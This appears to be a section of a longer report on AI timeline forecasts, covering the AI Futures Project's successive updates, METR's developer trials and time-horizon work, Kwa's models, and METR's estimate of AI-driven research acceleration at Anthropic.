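The dates in the top row are a few months earlier than the ones Kokotajlo and Lifland gave when the December model came out. The November row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company. An Automated Coder replaces only the programmers.

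### Grading AI 2027

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1x means progress matched the scenario and 0.5x means it was half as fast. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They preferred to group the quantitative predictions by category before averaging, which gives 58% to 66%. Without grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

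Some measures were far behind the scenario and others slightly ahead. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon kept pace with a typical run of the April 2025 model, but not with the mistaken curve the team had circulated.

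Uplift was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Although they thought AI had become more useful during the year, the lower starting point meant that their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the start of the scenario. They give no reason for the lower estimate in their summary. Lifland had cited downlift when he moved his AGI date in July 2025, so METR's trial may well have contributed.

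They rated the scenario's claim that coding agents were "sometimes saving hours or even days" more favorably, calling it fairly accurate. Their evidence was that revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $500 million a year by September 2025, but revenue doesn't show that anyone saved days of work.

A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction. The forecasters themselves estimated uplift at only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. This answers the critic's point that revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but it does not change the uplift figure.

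The forecasters also used the grading to produce a date. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, so

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

A pace of 65% puts the date at the end of 2027. In February the AI Futures Project expected a later date, around mid-2028, because it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. By July, more data had raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, which gives the summer of 2027. In August uplift still lagged the other measures, and the project acknowledged that a lowered starting point makes "pace" an awkward way to describe uplift.

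### The April update

In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier and Lifland's nearly two years earlier. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Nearly all the changes to the model concerned time horizons.

| Parameter or input | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
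| Time-horizon data | METR's version 1.0 | Version 1.1, with Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New measurements |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | The new version's faster trend, which new models continued |
| 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs (Kokotajlo) | 3 years | 1 year | Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him |
| Present coding uplift | Late-2025 estimate | Slightly updated | Time had passed |

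Kokotajlo's lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time. He based it on his impression of one model's ability rather than on a measurement of work.

The forecasters mainly cited revenue as real-world evidence. Claude Code's revenue had reached $2.5 billion a year by early February, five times its September level, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

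The forecasters did not add revenue to the model in April or say how much of the shift revenue explains. They also did not mention METR's second developer trial, which METR had reported on in February. The April change was therefore a response to benchmark results, with revenue as supporting evidence.

### Two new anchors

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that dating the Automated Coder from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizon doublings get easier, which could lead to vastly different dates. The update therefore added two more ways to set the date, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue.

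Under the uplift method, an error in the estimate of present-day uplift could move the forecast date by years, whereas in December it would have made little difference. The model converts AI ability into coding labor based on how much AI helps today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread, and the ability level at which AI can do all of them. The time-horizon method sets that ability level directly. In the uplift method, the forecaster instead estimates how fast uplift is growing, and the model calculates the ability level that fits.

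The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it achieved an Automated Coder. Annual revenue growth had been tenfold, but the team expected it to slow and used fivefold to sevenfold. The team acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

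Each forecaster set their own weights for the methods, and they gave uplift the most weight. They reasoned that it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and that uplift seems to grow more nearly exponentially. Researchers could not yet measure uplift reliably, and the forecasters acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure.

### Working the uplift formula

The authors also offered a simpler version with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain. The time to the Automated Coder is then

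months = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here U_now is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo sets U_now at 2x, U_AC at 20x and D at five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The target matters fairly little, and much less than present uplift. The full model gives 32x at the milestone, and using that figure would add only three and a half months.

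| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Date if the gain doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's second trial | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's second trial | 8.9 | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |

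Because so many developers had avoided the second trial, METR thought the trial's results were too low, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. His 2x estimate also drew on the staff survey and a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI was multiplying all AI research labor, not only coding, by 1.7. The trial influenced his central estimate less than it influenced the bottom of his range.

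The formula cannot use METR's first trial, because the trial's result of 0.84x makes the gain negative, and repeatedly doubling a negative number never produces 19. The method therefore works only for a forecaster who already believes AI is speeding up developers.

Each column of the table also holds the doubling time fixed while present uplift changes, though in practice the two are connected. Someone who prefers 1.04x because they think staff surveys are inflated has little reason to keep a doubling time taken from the same surveys. Each extra month of doubling time delays the milestone by about four months if present uplift is 2x and about nine months if it is 1.04x, so a sceptic could reach a date later than spring 2030.

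### Anthropic's staff surveys

The doubling time came mainly from two sets of answers by Anthropic staff. The median reported uplift was 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme answers, was 4x. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each.

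The team thought this overstated the trend because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. They recalculated as if a model that strong had arrived on the date predicted by the long-run benchmark trend, and got about three and a half months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

The two surveys are hard to compare because the 2025 group was 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and because the team compared a median with a geometric mean. The choice of average can make a big difference. A system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x among the same group of heavy users. Switching from that median to that mean would more than double the gain above 1x with no change in anyone's answers. In the online discussion wunan started about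 the card, one reader didn't believe the numbers, citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overstate their uplift but argues that the doubling time still holds unless the bias has grown a lot. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, but they may exaggerate in other ways. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had given them a 1.25x uplift, the same figure Anthropic's staff reported in 2025, but METR measured 0.84x. Dividing both survey answers by the same factor turns 1.25x into 0.84x and 4x into 2.7x. Uplift then starts below one, so a doubling time can't be calculated. AI would have gone from a hindrance to a large help, which is faster growth than the survey trend suggests.

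The bias could also have grown with excitement about AI, which would make the trend too steep. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that the true figure was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. Replacing 4x with 1.75x, while keeping the team's correction for the strength of Mythos Preview, makes the doubling time about eight months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2029, about a year later.

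Others have tried to get better survey answers or avoid surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since someone can produce far more output without producing much more that their team wants. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

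### Three forecasts that agreed

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. His Automated Coder median was November 2027, six months before the simple formula's date, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. In the full model, the gain doubles faster as AI approaches full automation, partly because AI speeds up the research that improves it. He also moved the date one month earlier because of the *AI 2027* grading.

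The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person's guesses went into all of them and they share the same projections of computing power. The team acknowledged that they might have chosen values that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

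Lifland and Halstead both gave later dates than Kokotajlo, with much wider intervals. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070 and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Halstead worried that AI's judgement and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the uplift trend. But he also cited early results from the company P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose good research directions about as well as expert humans in tasks with checkable answers.

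A reader raised a more basic objection to the uplift method: no matter how much AI speeds up programmers, it could still be useless without them, so the speed-up may not show when a company would fire its programmers. The model assumes the two are linked, because tasks that AI can't do hold back all the others, and a very large uplift therefore requires AI that can do nearly everything. Forecasters could test this assumption only as AI gets close to full automation.

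From August on, the dates are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this.

### METR's estimate and the November forecast

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to company data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an internal version of the ECI. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

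Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that figure to revise the team's forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The team's reconstruction of *AI 2027* does not reach that level until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. If METR is right, AI research reached that speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario, although in August the team had judged that reality was running behind it.

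A 1.7x speed-up of all AI progress is much bigger than a 1.7x coding uplift. Ajeya Cotra works through the example of doubling the pace of progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labor, the labor uplift has to be the square of that speed-up, about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she puts the labor uplift needed by late 2026 at about ten times.

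The November authors used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the gain in software research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
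| Extrapolation of Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the labor uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |

The staff reports gave the latest date, even though the authors thought the reports might be too optimistic, and the model gave the earliest. In the runs that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste was already about equal to a median researcher's in September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because it selected runs in which AI's contribution was growing more slowly. Few runs matched METR's estimate, so these dates come from unusual runs of the August model. If the estimate exposed a flaw in how the model works, selecting matching runs would not fix it.

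The team considered both wrong parameter values and a wrong model structure as explanations for the failure, but called its analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no firm conclusion. One notable input is the rate of current progress, which the team had set in August at 15 ECI points a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic's internal models since October 2025 was about 29, up from 15 before. The August model also treated the jump with Mythos Preview as a departure from the trend, but Anthropic's later internal models suggest that it was part of a lasting acceleration. Halstead had warned in August that some of the model's data dated from December and might miss faster progress in 2026.

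All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as their biggest source of evidence. The report only partly fits the definition of field evidence, because METR measured the pace of progress with benchmarks but used internal data and interviews to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with real research.

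### Objections to the November forecast

METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its judgement, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. As 凤凰网 notes, the AI Futures Project itself pointed out that a public curve supports the 1.9x, while far less public evidence supports the 80% share and the 1.7x that follows from it.

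Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had not expected so many people to be surprised. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. He agreed that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace, but the internal models rule that reading out. He still thought the new forecast went slightly too far, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

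Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR but later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli calculated that doubling the usual growth in experimental compute would speed up progress 1.24x even if AI's help stayed the same. He also thought a company whose researchers became more productive would be foolish not to give them more compute.

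If he is right, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed, and the model runs selected to match 1.7x were the wrong ones to use. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is less affected, because it depends only on the recent pace continuing, whatever caused it. But a company can't keep speeding up its growth in experimental compute forever, so that pace might not last.

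Tadepalli also doubted the labor uplift that METR's figure seems to require. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI was making them up to 12 times faster in October 2026. Cotra noted this was close to her estimate of ten, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had needed only a 7x uplift to explain most of the acceleration. But he calculated that even at 7x, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its frontier AI models, and he suspected its researchers would reject that trade.

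When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their staff to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x. That figure understates the total uplift because it excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, it shows how much a question's wording can change the uplift people report, since asking what researchers would trade for AI makes them think about everything AI can't replace.

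His other objection concerns the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything. The AI Futures Project's model treats this step as more AI research, but many people with long timelines think it will depend on slower work outside AI labs, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

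Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks their AI could complete. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times longer than both. Part of the gap may come from what each company counts as a task. METR's scale also uses the working times of capable outsiders, who are much slower than people who know the code. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That objection is more serious for the team's time-horizon method than for its uplift method, but it also raises doubts about how well benchmark gains at Anthropic translate into research.

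Tadepalli also compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind. He thought DeepMind's published results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. Yet Google's newest public models had roughly caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's after being far behind six months earlier, which should have been hard if AI uplift now determined who was ahead. He acknowledged that Google's unreleased models were probably still behind.

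## METR: the evaluators who ran the developer trial

METR published both the time-horizon trend that forecasters extrapolate and the developer trial that seemed to contradict it. It did not withdraw the trend after the trial. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors still stood by a doubling time of six or seven months and a straight extrapolation that reaches a one-month horizon around 2030. METR also began to measure AI's effect on research more directly. It reran the trial, checked Anthropic's claims about its own staff, and in autumn 2026 sent a team into Anthropic to estimate how much faster AI research was going.

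### Reconciling the trend with the trial

In August 2025 METR tested whether automatic scoring explained part of the conflict. It gave 18 tasks from the developer trial, drawn from two of the large projects, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On about 38% of them the agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which is how a benchmark would score it. METR's reviewers then read the code and found none that a maintainer could merge, meaning accept into the project, without changes. The usual problems were thin testing, missing documentation, bad formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would also not merge many of the solutions that pass the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench.

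This explains why an agent working alone is less useful than its score suggests, but it doesn't fully explain a slowdown. Code that passes its tests but needs repair still gives a developer a head start, which ought to save some time. AI slows a developer down only if prompting, waiting, checking and repair take longer than the work it saves. The January note identifies these times as the missing data needed to convert time horizons into research speed. Researchers would have to use screen recordings or detailed logs to measure how long a person spends on each step when an AI with a given horizon helps with a task of a given length.

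The note also warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean an AI can be trusted with every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate above 98%. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. Horizons also vary by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require reading a computer screen than on software tasks. If that ratio held, an AI with a one-month software horizon would have a horizon of only two to four hours on screen work, which matters for forecasting the automation of remote jobs.

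The measurements of single models are also rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace. The growth rate is known more precisely than any single model's horizon, but it had changed too. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, a doubling every three and a half months, in the same year that the trial seemed to count against the trend.

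By February 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks even in METR's enlarged set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### The second trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some small or recent ones. They worked in 143 code repositories, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks, over three times as many as in the first trial. The design was largely the same, but by then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code with little supervision.

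| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero effect. The estimated effect of AI on speed was much better for the returning developers than for the first trial's group, though the two intervals overlap slightly, between 2% and 9% slower. Only 10 of the original 16 developers took part again, and nobody knows how the other six would have done.

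### Why METR called the result unreliable

METR (2026) concluded that the trial gave a poor signal of AI's real effect, mainly because certain developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to join, because taking part meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours unaided.

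METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to accept the study's rules. METR thought their higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide some or all of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each, with or without AI. The other four each take four hours by hand and one hour with AI. AI cuts the total from 28 hours to 16, an uplift of 1.75x. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial finds no effect. If the developer also submits two of the others, it finds a 30% time saving, or an uplift of about 1.4x. The coin flip still assigns the submitted tasks fairly, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on the withheld ones.

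Other problems affected the tasks that remained in the study. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to say how long either took. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longer ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could make AI look more useful than it is. A few developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, and some chose different kinds of tasks to suit the agents. An hour saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than an hour saved on necessary work. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks, and concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

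### A sound correction or an excuse

METR measured a small gain and then argued that the real gain was larger. That argument deserves some suspicion because METR made it after seeing an awkward result, and because it depends on developers' beliefs about AI, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial.

Several things count in METR's favor. It named this risk in the first trial's paper, before it had a second result to defend. It published the raw estimates and the data. It did not offer a corrected figure, and called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". Developers' reports of withholding tasks are also a more reliable kind of evidence than guesses about speed, since people usually know whether they have held a task back. And although developers in the first trial misjudged AI's overall effect, they ranked tasks fairly well by how much AI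 helped, so the tasks they withheld probably were ones where AI helps more than average.

The size of the correction is much less certain. An independent reanalysis of METR's public data found that AI cut task time by 6% overall. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. The analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable cases in the data. Even with choices that deliberately favored large effects, the result was a 20% cut, an uplift of 1.25x.

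If half the work is missing from the data and the observed half shows a 6% saving, AI would have to cut the time on the missing half by 94% to produce a 2x uplift overall. Even the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of only 90%, and nobody knows how common such tasks are. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but the trial can't show how large it is. In its progress report for the same months, METR described the result as evidence that recent models cause "material acceleration", which is a more confident claim than the trial data allow.

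The problem should get worse as AI improves, because developers will be more reluctant to work without it. Kokotajlo's wish for a good uplift study every six months therefore depends on new designs. METR listed short, intensive experiments at higher pay and a return to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It also listed assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, but this would deter even more of them and make small effects harder to detect.

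### Kwa's simpler timelines model

Two weeks before METR published those results, Thomas Kwa, who led the time-horizon paper, published his own forecasting model. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and it predicts about 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

The central variable is f, the share of AI research that AI can do. It rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Research effort then depends on f, on human research labor L and on computing power C:

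R = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

If AI does half the work and people concentrate on the other half, their labor counts double. Extra labor gives diminishing returns, and Kwa estimated the exponent α at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so a tenfold gain in labor makes research only 1.3 to 2 times as fast. As in the AI Futures Project's model, research effort then raises effective compute, which raises f again. The forecaster has to supply the growth of labor and computing power, the rate at which research gets harder, today's value of f, and the steepness of the curve.

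The last two values come from present uplift. Kwa, who had pressed the AI Futures Project on its evidence, supposed that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The second figure implies an uplift of 1 / (1 − 0.375), or 1.6x. If f is the share of the work AI can do, ln(f / (1 − f)) rises in a straight line on this type of S-shaped curve. It rose by 0.88 in that year, from −1.39 to −0.51, and has to reach 4.6 for f to be 99%. That takes another 5.8 years if effective compute keeps growing at the same pace, which gives late 2031, close to the date from the full model.

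The AI Futures Project had meant to estimate present uplift at 1.8x, and 1.6x was an earlier value left uncorrected. With 1.8x, the same calculation gives early 2030, so a change of 0.2 in a number nobody had measured moves the date by about 20 months. Like the AI Futures Project's uplift formula, the calculation can't use the result of METR's first trial.

The main difference between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is that Kwa does not use time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full automation needs. The January note on the limits of time horizons gives the reason. The December model's forecast depends heavily on how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets, and changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa also models research taste and coding together rather than separately, and his formula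 gives smaller labor gains. When AI does 90% of the tasks, his formula multiplies labor by 10, while the AI Futures Project's formula, assuming free AI labor, multiplies it by 32.

A member of the AI Futures Project doubted that uplift could give much tighter estimates than time horizons, but thought better data in a year or two might change that. Six months later, the project gave uplift the most weight. Another objection was that the model seemed far too sure of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were less certain than its output. He also acknowledged that he had no hard data on uplift yet and was relying on guesses, so the model's values did not come from field evidence, even though field studies can measure uplift.

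### From lines of code to research speed

In July 2026 Kwa worked out how much more research each person must be doing, given Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, if the new code is as good as the old. The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

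He started with a standard formula from economics in which research output Y depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

Y = code^β · other^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he set at half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and AI does nothing for the other work, Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This factor is the researcher uplift, so AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

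Kwa varied how well extra code can replace thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and found that this hardly changed the answer.

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Very easily | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they must write it extremely fast to produce eight times as much, which frees most of their day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they write code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the total. The two effects roughly cancel. Other work can't be a strict bottleneck, because code output could then at most double.

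Kwa's argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. A sceptic who is sure that other work is a tight bottleneck can conclude from the same figures that researchers are writing far more code than is useful, because coding has become easy and fun.

Kwa took several such objections seriously. If AI helps less with the code that matters most, uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and his central estimate was about 2.5x. AI also writes longer code. To adjust for this, he used data from METR's first trial, in which ten developers who worked on tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and researcher uplift to about 2x. He doubted that longer code explained more than that, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old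 level within about half a year, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

Nate Rush, a METR colleague who helped run the first trial, thought Kwa had put too much weight on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 times. The formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for the spring.

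Kwa converted researcher uplift into research speed with a rule of Greenblatt's that raises labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.5x then makes research about 1.66 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5x. He therefore saw no conflict with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. But the statement didn't reassure him, because an uplift of 3.5x would mean that AI did more than 90% of the coding, so a company that waits for a doubling before raising the alarm would be waiting for something close to full automation.

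### Checking Anthropic's account of itself

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

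More broadly, METR objected that the report considered full automation but overlooked a large speed-up before it, which could also be dangerous. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other indicators that would show acceleration earlier.

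Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

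A figure near two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic project, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

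### Inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes their access. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR did not ask for or get direct access to the unreleased models.

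METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the newest internal models were included.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR saw two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less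 than its rivals do.

METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. The table applies that share, and a lower share of 50%, to each estimate of the pace.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's multiplier if its share is 80% | AI's multiplier if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.05x |
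| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| Main analysis, low end | 1.5x | 1.40x | 1.25x |
| Main analysis, central | 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| Main analysis, high end | 2.8x | 2.44x | 1.90x |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9x | 2.52x | 1.95x |

The AI Futures Project built its November forecast on the 1.72x in the central row. Most of METR's team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was running at about twice the old rate, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The team based this judgement on both the index and the internal evidence that Anthropic redacted.

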